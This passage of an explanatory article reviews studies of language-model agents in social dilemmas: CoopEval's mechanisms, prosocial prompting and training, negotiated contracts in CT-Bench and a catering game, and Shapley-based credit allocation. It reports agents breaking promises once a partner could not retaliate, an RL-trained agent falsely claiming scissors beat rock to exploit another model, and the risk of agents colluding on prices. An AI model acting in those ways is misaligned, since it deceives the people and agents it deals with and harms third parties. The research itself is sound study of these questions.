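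The equilibrium in the theorem is subgame perfect, meaning that each player's strategy is still its best choice after any sequence of moves. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

The theorem does not guarantee that players will reach the better outcome. If every player expects the others to defect and reject every contract, no player can gain by acting differently alone. Such an equilibrium exists under all four mechanisms, so players also need some reason to expect each other to cooperate.

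The theorem also does not identify a fair split. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one player could demand to defect in every third round while the other always cooperates. Over three rounds, the first player gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 points and the other gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. Mutual defection would give each only 3, so a threat to defect permanently can sustain this arrangement if both expect the game to last long enough.

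In the Escape Room, likewise, selfish agents could sign a contract for any payment between 1 and 10, however lopsided the result.

### Four dilemmas and six models

*CoopEval* tests whether language models reach the cooperative outcomes that the theorem allows. Its other three games pose different difficulties from the Prisoner's Dilemma:

- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pool, which the program multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. Everybody gets 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. Each contribution returns only half a point to the player that made it.
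- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2. Both would like to name 5, but naming 4 against a 5 brings 6 points. The same temptation to undercut continues down to 2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put a further $4 into a business that multiplies money by four, and the business owner decides whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 points if the investor invests and the owner shares. If the owner keeps everything, the owner gets 20 and the investor gets 0. If neither cooperates, both get 4.

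The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. None is among the strongest models now in use. Tewolde and colleagues removed the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels so that models could not recall the standard answer. Each model gave a probability for each action, and the program drew one action from those probabilities. The experiment covered more than 50,000 decisions.

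For mediation and contracts, each agent first proposed a design. The agents then voted on the proposals, approving as many as they liked, and played under the winner. A contract could set only one whole number for each action, the amount that a player taking it would receive from the others or pay to them. (Contracts that agents negotiate in free text can be much more detailed.)

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. This did not depend on reasoning, since Qwen and the non-reasoning version of Gemini defected too. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that modern models learn to defect from reasoning texts in their training data, even if they do not reason at length themselves. The selfish prompt is another likely cause.

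The next table shows the average payoff for each mechanism on a scale from 0% (everybody defects) to 100% (everybody cooperates). The percentages for individual games are calculated from the average payoffs in the paper's appendix.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
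| Reputation, short record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, long record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts did best overall, mostly because of the public goods game, in which other mechanisms recovered less than half of the possible gain. A contract can make contributing the best choice whatever the others do. When the game is repeated, a player can punish a free-rider only by not contributing, which also hurts the third player.

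The agents were fairly good at designing mechanisms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for every player to delegate. Cooperation was at least weakly dominant under 94% of the contracts proposed for the public goods game and 81% of those proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Contracts were harder to design for the trust game, where 83% of Claude's succeeded, compared with 50% to 67% of the other models'.

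A few bad proposals did little damage because the agents could vote for a better one. The bigger problem under mediation was that GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator even when the winning design was sound.

### Why changing partners reduced cooperation

Replacing a fixed partner with a new one each round reduced the average gain from 59% to 32% with the short record and 23% with the long one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theory requires the same chance of another round whether partners are fixed or new, yet the average gain still fell from 77% to 41% with the short record and 36% with the long one.

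Cooperation often failed at the start, before anyone had a record. In the first round of the public goods and Traveler's Dilemma games, the models other than Gemini free-rode or undercut 50% to 100% of the time. Their victims' later partners saw a record full of defections. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last match. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners with no record, so a good reputation brought little reward.

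Tewolde and colleagues tested whether the advantage of fixed partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma would hold under other settings. They changed the visible history from three rounds to two or four, and the chance of another round from 80% to 70% or 90%. Repetition, which keeps partners fixed, did better at every setting, with average payoffs between 1.77 and 1.86 points, compared with 1.32 to 1.54 for reputation.

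The same tests give much weaker support to the claim that the long record does more harm than good, because the long record produced a higher payoff than the short one in two of the five settings. With the short record, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. In theory, the payoff should have risen, because a good reputation is worth more in a longer game. The models may have struggled to interpret histories that contained many different players.

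### The gains were not equally shared

The mechanisms that raised the total most also produced the largest differences between models. These figures are averages over all four games, on the same scale as before.

| Model | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 65% | 85% | 114% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 63% | 87% | 106% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 76% | 83% |
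| Qwen3-30B | 54% | 58% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 86% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 24% | 45% |

A score above 100% means a model got more than it would have if everybody had cooperated, so it must have gained at another player's expense. Side payments make this possible even when the whole group does well. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that players get if nobody contributes, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between repetitions (±0.62), so the exact figure is unreliable. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

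Mediation can also favour capable players, sometimes at the expense of those that don't use the mediator properly. An agent that delegates gets 3 points when its partner cooperates without delegating, because the mediator defects on its behalf. This probably explains why Claude averaged 2.08 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma with mediation, slightly more than mutual cooperation gives, while GPT-4o averaged 1.31.

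### When users switch to better-paying agents

Users may replace an agent that earns little with one that earns more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which types that earn more than average become a larger share of the population. They started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps. The models did not learn or change.

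Selection strengthened cooperation when the rules made it profitable. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative agents disappeared and the average payoff fell from 7% to 2% of the possible gain. The average payoff rose from 59% to 99% under repetition, and to almost exactly 100% under mediation and contracts. The researchers could not run this test for reputation, because a player's payoff under that mechanism depends on a whole population of changing partners.

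The starting mix of strategies can matter, though, as it did with tit for tat. Suppose some players follow grim trigger and the rest always defect, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Two grim-trigger players expect 10 points each, and two defectors expect 5 each. When the two types meet, the grim-trigger player expects 4 and the defector 7. If *x* is the share of grim-trigger players, they average 4 + 6*x* and defectors average 5 + 2*x*. Cooperation therefore spreads only if grim-trigger players start as more than a quarter of the population.

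A good mediator works without this critical mass. If a share *x* of players delegate and the others defect, delegators average 1 + *x* and defectors average 1, so even a small group of delegators earns more than the rest. The result for repetition is therefore more surprising, but it depends on a population in which most models were willing to cooperate from the start.

### The reasons the models gave

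Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort the models' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification, with several allowed for each decision. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and finding an equilibrium, even when the models cooperated. In the public goods game, models cited their own payoff in about 90% of decisions. In repeated games, they also mentioned trust and their influence on the partner's later moves. In the reputation games, they cited uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of decisions.

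The models almost never mentioned reducing inequality when they wrote out their reasoning. They seem to have cooperated for the reasons the theory assumes, which is encouraging for anyone who wants selfish agents to cooperate. It also suggests that a fair division would have to come from the rules, since these agents were not looking for one. This evidence has two weaknesses: written reasoning may not show why a model acted, and GPT-5.2 judged its own reasoning along with that of the other models.

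### Prompting agents to be kind

Developers and users can also try to change the players instead of the game. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) gave three versions of GPT-3.5 short descriptions of a character, such as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless trader. In each role, the model played six rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against simple programs that always cooperated, always defected, or copied the model's last move. It also played a one-shot dictator game, in which it alone decided how to divide money with a partner.

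| Character | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation score in the dictator game (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 62% | 0.38 |
| Neutral | 56% | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 41% | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 34% | 0.03 |

The descriptions changed behaviour in the expected direction, though even selfish characters cooperated in two-fifths of rounds. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current agents behave. The more lasting lesson is that altruistic characters can be exploited. With the newest of the three versions, they cooperated at least 75% of the time whatever their partner did.

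In this version of the game, mutual defection pays each player $3, and a lone defector gets $7 while its partner gets nothing. An altruist that cooperates 75% of the time with a partner that always defects therefore earns 0.25 × 3 = $0.75 per round. The defector earns 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = $6, twice what it would earn against another defector.

### Training agents to have moral preferences

Developers can also build cooperation into a model through further training. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), using rewards based on moral theories. A utilitarian reward counts the benefit to everybody, and a deontological one depends on whether an action follows a moral rule. According to *MoralReason* (2025), the trained behaviour carried over to similar games, but the training and test games were too alike to show that it would generalise further.

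*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training copies of GPT-4o to imitate the decisions of a selfish player and a moral player in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves after the other. The researchers calculated those decisions with economic formulas. The moral player follows an economic model called *homo moralis*, which gives some weight to what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

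Such training can lead an agent to cooperate even with a partner that always exploits it. Suppose an agent in the simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma has a utilitarian reward, meaning it wants to maximise the total payoff. If its partner cooperates, the total is 4 points if the agent cooperates and 3 if it defects. If its partner defects, the totals are 3 and 2. The agent should therefore cooperate every time. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites research that found that, in practice, ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but also make models easier for selfish agents to exploit.

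### Training agents to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried to train agents that would cooperate without being easy to exploit. They first tested ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each model learns by trial and error to increase its own reward. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in each of the three test games. This is troubling because developers use similar methods to make agents better at their tasks, and could make them greedy without intending to.

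One of the test games, Trust-and-Split, requires communication. Two players divide ten coins in each round. Each privately gets a rock, paper or scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each and then state how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets 100. Both are equally likely to hold the winning hand, so each averages 50 points per round if they cooperate this way and 27.5 if both always ask for all ten.

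The researchers then used a training method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result. Ordinary training reinforces actions with a positive advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment adds a further term, roughly

β × (the other player's advantage now) × (the agent's own past advantages, with recent rounds counting most),

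where β sets the strength of the effect. If the agent has done well recently, the term reinforces actions that help the other player. If it has done badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt the other player. The agent thus learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment.

The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split for agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. The unconditional cooperators learned from a reward equal to the sum of both players' points.

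| Agent | Opponent | Agent's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Unconditional cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocator | Reciprocator | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocator | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocator | Unconditional cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The reciprocators lost very little to greedy opponents and got most of the benefit of cooperating with each other. They also somewhat exploited unconditional cooperators, so their restraint depended partly on the other side's ability to retaliate.

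In a harder test, Piche and colleagues trained new selfish agents against fixed opponents. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model run with low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to take most of the gains. It sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim. Against an opponent that reciprocated, the new agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned a higher reward.

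The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents. With the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires access to the other player's rewards, although the finished agent does not. All the games had only two players, who could see each other's past actions.

### Who has to adopt it, and who has to enforce it

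Tewolde and colleagues object that prosocial prompts and training depend on the goodwill of users and developers. Users can remove the prompts and developers can skip the training, and both can have a strong incentive to do so, especially as reasoning models often contribute less to begin with.

In Trust-and-Split, an unconditional cooperator earns less than a greedy agent against either type of opponent (49.9 versus 50.6, and 17.5 versus 27.5). A user who cares only about points would therefore always choose the greedy agent.

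Suppose a share *x* of agents are reciprocators and the others are greedy. A reciprocator averages 41.6*x* + 26.2(1 − *x*) and a greedy agent averages 30.0*x* + 27.5(1 − *x*), so the reciprocator earns more once *x* exceeds about 10%. The true threshold could be quite different, since results varied a lot between training runs. Still, this kind of training needs only a modest number of early adopters, and partners that meet often enough for reciprocity to matter.

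Mechanisms don't depend on the players' goodwill, but they raise a problem of trust. Repetition needs no outside authority, only partners that recognise each other. Reputation needs accurate records and lasting identities, because otherwise a cheat could return under a new name and lose nothing. Mediation and contracts require the players to trust somebody to carry out the mediator's plan or collect the payments.

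Enforcement does not have to be perfect. If a lone defector pays *t* points only with probability *q*, cooperation remains dominant when *q* × *t* is more than 1. A payment of 2 requires enforcement more than half the time, and a payment of 5 requires it more than a fifth of the time, provided the defector has that much to pay. Now suppose one player delegates to a mediator, and the other fears that if it delegates too, the mediator will secretly cooperate for it and defect for the first player. Delegating gives the second player 2 points if the mediator is honest and 0 if not, while defecting gives it 1, so it should delegate only if it thinks the mediator is more likely than not to be honest.

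A trusted enforcer can also hold agents to harmful agreements. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation among agents may be collusion against everyone else. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment, for example, could use an enforceable contract to punish any seller that lowered its price.

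## Can agents bind themselves with contracts they write, and who gains?

A contract in *CoopEval* was one whole number for each action. Agents that act for people will often have to settle more, such as who does what and who pays for it. Researchers first tried contracts in which agents filled in a single number, and later let agents write the terms themselves.

### Filling in one number

In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues (2024) let programs that learn from rewards by trial and error make contracts with each other. One agent proposes a transfer of reward that depends on what the players do, and if the others accept, the contract binds everyone. The researchers proved that all subgame-perfect equilibria reach the highest possible total reward in games where every player sees everything and the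 choice of contracts is rich enough.

This result is stronger than the theorem in *CoopEval*, which shows only that a good equilibrium exists. The difference arises because the proposer can keep the whole gain, as in the ultimatum game, and so looks for the contract with the largest gain.

In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried similar contracts with GPT-4 agents. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two shops each earn $20 if both charge a low price and $10 if both charge a high one. If only one charges a high price, it earns $30 and the other earns nothing. In a sample run, GPT-4 proposed that a shop charging the high price should pay the other $15. With that payment, each shop earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does.

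The researchers report that contracts raised the total reward in this game from 20 to 60. But the shops in the sample run can earn at most $40 between them, so the reported figures must come from different payoffs or contain a mistake.

In a public goods game, contracts raised the total by 40%, and agents contributed everything in eight of ten runs. In one run, an agent refused to sign and kept its money, and the others began to copy it. GPT-4 was also worse at setting the penalty in this game. It suggested $50 for anyone who failed to invest the full $100. The paper's totals imply five players, so an investor gets back only $24 of its $100, and a selfish agent would rather pay the $50 penalty than lose $76 by investing.

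The hardest game was Harvest, in which apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. The contract penalized agents for picking isolated apples. It raised the total by 33%, and the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13. When Yan and colleagues let agents also choose their contract partners and how long contracts lasted, the agents did worse. GPT-4 sometimes agreed to a restriction on picking apples, picked them anyway and accepted the penalty. Each version had five runs, so these results are only suggestive.

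### A bargain over emeralds

In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (2023), Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues let language-model agents write plain-English contracts in the video game Minecraft. Two agents called Gizmo and Glitch could mine 12 pieces of iron, worth 4 emeralds each to Gizmo, and 6 diamonds, worth 5 emeralds each to Glitch. They quickly agreed that each should mine what it valued more, which gave Gizmo 48 emeralds and Glitch 30. They then haggled over how many emeralds Gizmo should give Glitch.

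| Proposal | Gizmo ends with | Glitch ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Gizmo offers 10 | 38 | 40 |
| Glitch asks for 14 | 34 | 44 |
| Gizmo offers 9 | 39 | 39 |
| Glitch asks for 11, Gizmo accepts | 37 | 41 |

Glitch asked for 14 because it did not subtract the payment from Gizmo's total. After Gizmo worked out the even split, Glitch argued that diamonds take more effort to mine. Gizmo then accepted 11 as "closer to an even split", although its own last offer had been even.

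In a second game, the agents had to keep a river clean so that mushrooms would grow back. They produced more under a contract that gave each agent a permanent job than under one that made them swap jobs regularly. Yocum and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, so the results are better evidence that agents can write such contracts than of how much the contracts help.

### Promises on a coloured board

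Wyse and colleagues systematically compared different forms of contract in CT-Bench, the trading game from the first section. Both agents start in the top left corner of a 4 by 4 board and try to reach the bottom right. Those two squares are green, and of the other 14, seven are red and seven are blue. One agent, Red, starts with 14 red chips and two green ones, and the other, Blue, starts with 14 blue chips and two green ones.

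The shortest route takes six steps, so an agent that pays for all of them has ten chips left and scores 20 + 5 × 10 = 70 points. The prompt gives each agent its own best route and its partner's, because the researchers wanted to test bargaining rather than route-finding.

The boards differ in the agents' outside options:

| Board type | Number of boards | What the agents can do alone |
|---|---|---|
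| Independent | 20 | Both can finish |
| Mutually dependent | 20 | Neither can finish, and each needs two of the other's chips |
| Asymmetric | 40 | Red can finish, but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips |

In the main version, agents cannot swap chips directly. Each can promise to pay for a certain number of its partner's future moves, but it can break the promise when the partner tries to move, so the hold-up problem arises again.

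The researchers then added contracts, which the agents could negotiate for up to eight turns before anyone moved. In a programmed tile contract, the agents agree on squares where one will pay for the other, and a program carries out the payments. A natural-language contract covers the same kind of deal, but the only record is the agents' conversation, which a language model judge rereads at each turn to decide whether the contract covers a move. In a points contract, each agent promises that if it reaches the goal, it will give the other between 0 and 20 of its final points.

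### From first offer to payment

A negotiation between two GPT-4.1 agents, Red and Blue, on a mutually dependent board shows how a programmed tile contract works. Red first offered red chips for two squares in return for two blue chips. Blue noticed that one of those two squares was blue, so a red chip would be useless there.

Blue also claimed that it could finish alone by a longer route, which is impossible on this type of board. This was probably confusion rather than a bluff, because the same message said that Blue could not pay for the red squares. Red accepted the claim anyway and offered a green chip as well. Blue then found another mistake in the list of squares, corrected it and proposed the final terms:

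| Square (row, column, counting from 0) | Who moves there | What the partner pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Red | Blue chip |
| 2, 1 | Red | Blue chip |
| 3, 2 | Red | Blue chip |
| 2, 0 | Blue | Red chip |
| 3, 1 | Blue | Red chip |
| 3, 3 (the goal) | Blue | Green chip |

Once the agents agree, the judge model turns the terms into a structured record, which both agents must confirm. When Red steps onto the first square in the table, the program takes the chip for that move from Blue. An agent that owes a chip it no longer has immediately gets a final score of 0. If both agents follow their planned routes, each uses three chips on its own moves and three on its partner's, so each finishes with 70 points.

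With a natural-language contract, the judge would have had to infer from the same conversation that the last list replaced the earlier, mistaken ones.

### Who needed a contract

The table shows the joint payoff as a share of the maximum of 140, averaged over all 80 boards. The last column shows how often agents broke promises to pay for a move when they had no contract.

| Model | No contract | Points contract | Natural-language contract | Programmed tile contract | Promises broken |
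|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Maverick | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 13% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 1% |
| LLaMA Scout | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 23% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 39% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 94% |
| Average reported | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 32% |

Programmed tile contracts raised the average from 0.77 to 0.89, but nearly all of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which did worst without a contract. The other three models did almost as well without a contract as with one. Broken promises don't fully explain the pattern, since LLaMA Scout broke more than half of its promises yet gained nothing from a tile contract.

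On mutually dependent boards, both agents finished in 79% of games with a programmed tile contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a natural-language one. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, roughly 2.6 per game. The agents needed four chips from each other in total, so they usually had to make further deals during play. They accepted 0.7 such deals per game with natural-language contracts, compared with 1.4 with programmed ones. When they refused a deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time with natural-language contracts and 74% with programmed ones. They seem to have treated the vague natural-language agreements as already covering everything they needed.

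Mistakes by the judge are another possible explanation. Wyse and colleagues found only three moves that the contract did not cover among the 1,155 that the judge approved under natural-language contracts. That check does not measure wrong refusals, which could leave an agent stranded. These probably weren't common, though, because agents made almost the same number of moves under both kinds of tile contract in a version of the game with ordinary trading.

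In that version, agents swap chips immediately, so neither has to trust the other to hand over chips later. Programmed tile contracts raised the average joint payoff only from 0.81 to 0.84. This fits the idea that a contract helps most when one side must act first.

### The weaker agent gained most

On asymmetric boards, programmed tile contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and left Red's about the same. Of these contracts, 49% had each agent pay for the same number of squares, even though Red might have demanded more for its help because it could finish alone and Blue could not.

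Without a contract, there was no asymmetric board on which both agents did better than they could alone, whereas with ordinary trading they did so on 20% of boards. Finding a deal that benefits both is difficult because Red already has a route on which it needs no help. Suppose that route takes six steps and earns Red 70 points. If Red gives Blue one chip and gets nothing back, it drops to 65. To gain, Red has to switch to a route with blue squares and have Blue supply the chips for at least two of them. Trading one red chip for two blue ones would give Red 75 points and Blue 65. Red therefore has to plan a new route and negotiate a contract for it at the same time. The researchers suggest that models often fail to do this and settle for a balanced exchange instead.

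A points contract avoids this problem because Red can keep its route and be compensated in points. In one negotiation, Red asked for 20 points in return for one red chip. Blue offered 5, then 15, and accepted 18, while Red promised none of its own points. Agents wrote one-sided contracts like this, in which only one agent was to receive points, on 39% of boards. The two Qwen models wrote them on 74% of asymmetric boards.

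These contracts can leave Blue with most of the surplus, even though they look unfair to Blue. If Red could get 70 points alone and Blue none, the deal for 18 points would leave Red with 65 + 18 = 83 and Blue with 75 − 18 = 57. Of the 70-point surplus, Red gets 13 and Blue 57. An even split would require a transfer of 40 points, twice the maximum the rules allow. On a mutually dependent board, where neither agent can finish alone, a one-sided transfer of 18 points would be much harder to justify.

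Even with points contracts, both agents beat their outside options on only 10% of asymmetric boards, compared with 6% with programmed tile contracts. A points contract gives Red a reason to help but does not transfer any chips, so the agents still have to arrange the moves. GPT-4.1 agents signed a points contract in every game, but both agents finished in only 46% of games.

### Which tactics paid

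Wyse and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check the negotiations for ten bargaining tactics. They then compared the points agents were due to receive under points contracts with the points those agents promised to give.

Ultimatums worked best for the agent in the stronger position. When Red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer on an asymmetric board, it secured an average of 7.4 more points than it gave. Agents that stressed the deadline gained 1.3 points on mutually dependent boards but usually lost points on asymmetric ones. These are only associations, because the agents chose their own tactics and may have used ultimatums when they already expected to win.

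The models also differed in how often they used certain arguments. Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74% of its negotiations, compared with 39% for the other models. The LLaMA models argued that their partner needed the deal more in 17.5% of theirs, compared with 54% for the others.

Red opened every negotiation. In points contracts, it secured about 60% of the points the agents promised each other, even on boards where both agents were equally strong. The split in programmed tile contracts was close to equal.

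To use a strong position, an agent also has to know about it. In a further test with GPT-4.1 on asymmetric boards, hiding each agent's chips and routes from the other protected the weaker side. The points Red secured exceeded the points it gave by 12.9 when the agents could see this information, but by only 5.1 when they couldn't.

### Contracts with an unreliable partner

The main results come from self-play, but Wyse and colleagues also ran 320 games between different models on mutually dependent boards. The table shows average scores in the games between GPT-4.1 and the much weaker Qwen-3-30B.

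| Who played Red | GPT-4.1, no contract | Qwen, no contract | GPT-4.1, tile contract | Qwen, tile contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 54.0 | 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 3.2 | 51.5 | 48.5 | 65.2 |

When Qwen played Red without a contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen used GPT-4.1's help to reach the goal and then stopped giving what it had promised. With a programmed tile contract, GPT-4.1 did far better because Qwen could no longer back out.

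Haiku 4.5, by contrast, kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1. Together the two models scored about 130 points without a contract and about 120 with a programmed tile contract. An agent with a trustworthy partner may therefore gain nothing from this kind of contract, and may even lose a little.

The exact figures are uncertain, since the researchers ran most models only once per board. When they ran GPT-4.1 five times, the order of the contract types stayed the same, but the share of games in which both agents finished with a natural-language contract differed by 10 percentage points from the single-run result. All six models are weaker than the best ones now in use.

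### When nobody enforces the contract

CT-Bench enforces its programmed contracts perfectly. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested newer models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) without enforcement. A customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in plain language, then carry it out over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Ingredients can spoil or change in price, and either side can break the contract.

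The agents agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of their contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal, mostly when prices and supplies were unpredictable. They included clauses for what should happen if something went wrong only when the prompt encouraged them to.

To study promise-keeping separately, the researchers gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and a programmed partner that kept its side as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, 90%, when it played the customer. It typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived, when the caterer could no longer retaliate. The theory of repeated games predicts that contracts will fail at this point.

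Some breaches by caterers may have been accidents, since a caterer can run out of ingredients. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of the caterers'. The models were no more reliable when contracts were easier to fulfil.

Agents in these games were prompted to maximise their own payoff. When Sajja and colleagues added an instruction not to break the contract first, or told the agents that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, but the agents earned less. Most of the cooperation in CT-Bench's programmed contracts may therefore depend on enforcement, and using a stronger model does not guarantee that an agent will keep a contract without it.

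Agents might also bind themselves by showing each other their code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each agent writes a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses an action. For example, a program could cooperate with an exact copy of itself and defect against everything else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, two agents that submit this program get 2 points each. If one of them submits a program that always defects, that agent gets 1, because the other program detects the different code and defects too. Nobody has to collect a penalty, but the agents still need a guarantee that the code they read is the code that will run.

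## Does paying agents by contribution produce cooperation and fair shares?

The agents in CT-Bench negotiated their contracts before anyone moved. Agents could instead do the work first and then divide the joint reward according to each agent's contribution, which researchers call credit allocation.

The public goods game in *CoopEval* shows why paying agents by contribution could produce cooperation. Each player can keep 1 point or contribute it. Contributing adds 1.5 points to the pool but returns only 0.5 to the contributor, so a selfish player keeps its point. If the program instead paid each contributor the 1.5 points it added, a selfish player would contribute, and the program would pay out no more than before.

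In that game, anyone can see what each player added. But in most joint work, one agent's effort is worth little without another's, so somebody has to work out how much of the result each agent caused. In theory, this can be done with the Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds to every group it could join. *Shapley-Coop*, the method that Hua and colleagues tested in the Escape Room, is meant to get selfish agents to arrive at this value by reasoning.

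### How Shapley-Coop works

The first of the method's three parts is a fixed format for messages. An agent can announce what it plans to do, propose a transfer of reward and give a reason, or answer a proposal by agreeing, disagreeing or making a counterproposal. Tags surround each message so that a program can extract it.

The second part is reasoning during the task, which takes three steps:

1. The agent roughly estimates what the group could earn if everyone cooperated.
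2. It judges whether its planned action would help or harm the others. The answer is only a plus or a minus, because nobody knows the exact payoffs yet.
3. It asks for payment if the action helps others and offers compensation if the action harms them.

In the third part, after the task ends, each agent adds up everyone's rewards, estimates how much lower the total would have been if it had not taken part, and converts that estimate into a Shapley value. The agents then negotiate how to divide the rewards, using these values as arguments.

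In the Escape Room, pulling the lever helps the other agent, so the agent who pulls it asks for payment. The agents then calculate Shapley values, which should lead them to a payment of 5.5.

Dividing the reward afterwards brings back the hold-up problem. The message format lets an agent disagree with any proposal, so a selfish door-taker that already has its 10 points should keep disagreeing until the payment is zero. The method also needs a way to make the door-taker pay, such as a binding contract or the prospect of meeting the same partner again.

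### Four versions of the Escape Room

Hua and colleagues compared the full method with three simpler versions, using copies of DeepSeek-V3 as the agents.

| What the agents could do | Did they cooperate? | How did they divide the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | Consistently failed | – |
| Plain negotiation about actions and payoffs | Occasionally | – |
| Negotiation with reasoning during the task | Yes | Often unfairly |
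| Full method | Yes | Close to each agent's contribution |

In the third version, the agents cooperated without calculating contributions. They only had to notice that pulling the lever helps someone else and deserves some payment. This suggests that the later division made the shares fairer but did not cause the cooperation.

Reasoning during the task left the shares uneven because a plus sign doesn't determine the size of the payment. It means the lever-puller should ask for payment, but any amount between 1 and 10 points leaves both agents better off. Hua and colleagues report that the first agent to reach an agreement may gain the most. They presumably mean the agent whose proposal the other accepts, since two agents reach an agreement at the same moment.

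The Escape Room is also a weak test of whether the full method finds the Shapley value, because agents that ignored contributions and split the points equally would have reached the same division. A version in which the door-taker could get 3 points alone would be more informative, because the Shapley value would then give it 6 of the 9 points.

### A mistake in the formula

The formula that Hua and colleagues print for the Shapley value contains the mistake mentioned earlier. In the same notation, with N for the full group, it is

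φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(N) − v(N without i) ].

The second bracket should be what agent i adds to each group C, but here it is the same number for every C. Because the weights in the first bracket add up to 1, the sum equals v(N) − v(N without i).

Under this formula, each agent in the Escape Room would therefore claim all 9 points instead of 4.5. An agent that pulled the lever and finished with −1 would ask for a payment of 10, while an agent that took the door and finished with 10 would offer a payment of 1. These two payments are the opposite ends of the bargaining range.

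A second problem is that "without i" is ambiguous. The paper defines the total as the sum of the rewards recorded in the finished game. If an agent only deletes its own rewards from that record, the total without the lever-puller is 10, so the lever-puller's contribution is −1. The door-taker's contribution is 10 by the same method. Each agent would then keep what the game gave it, and no payment would be made. To get a sensible answer, each agent has to work out what the other would have earned without it in the game.

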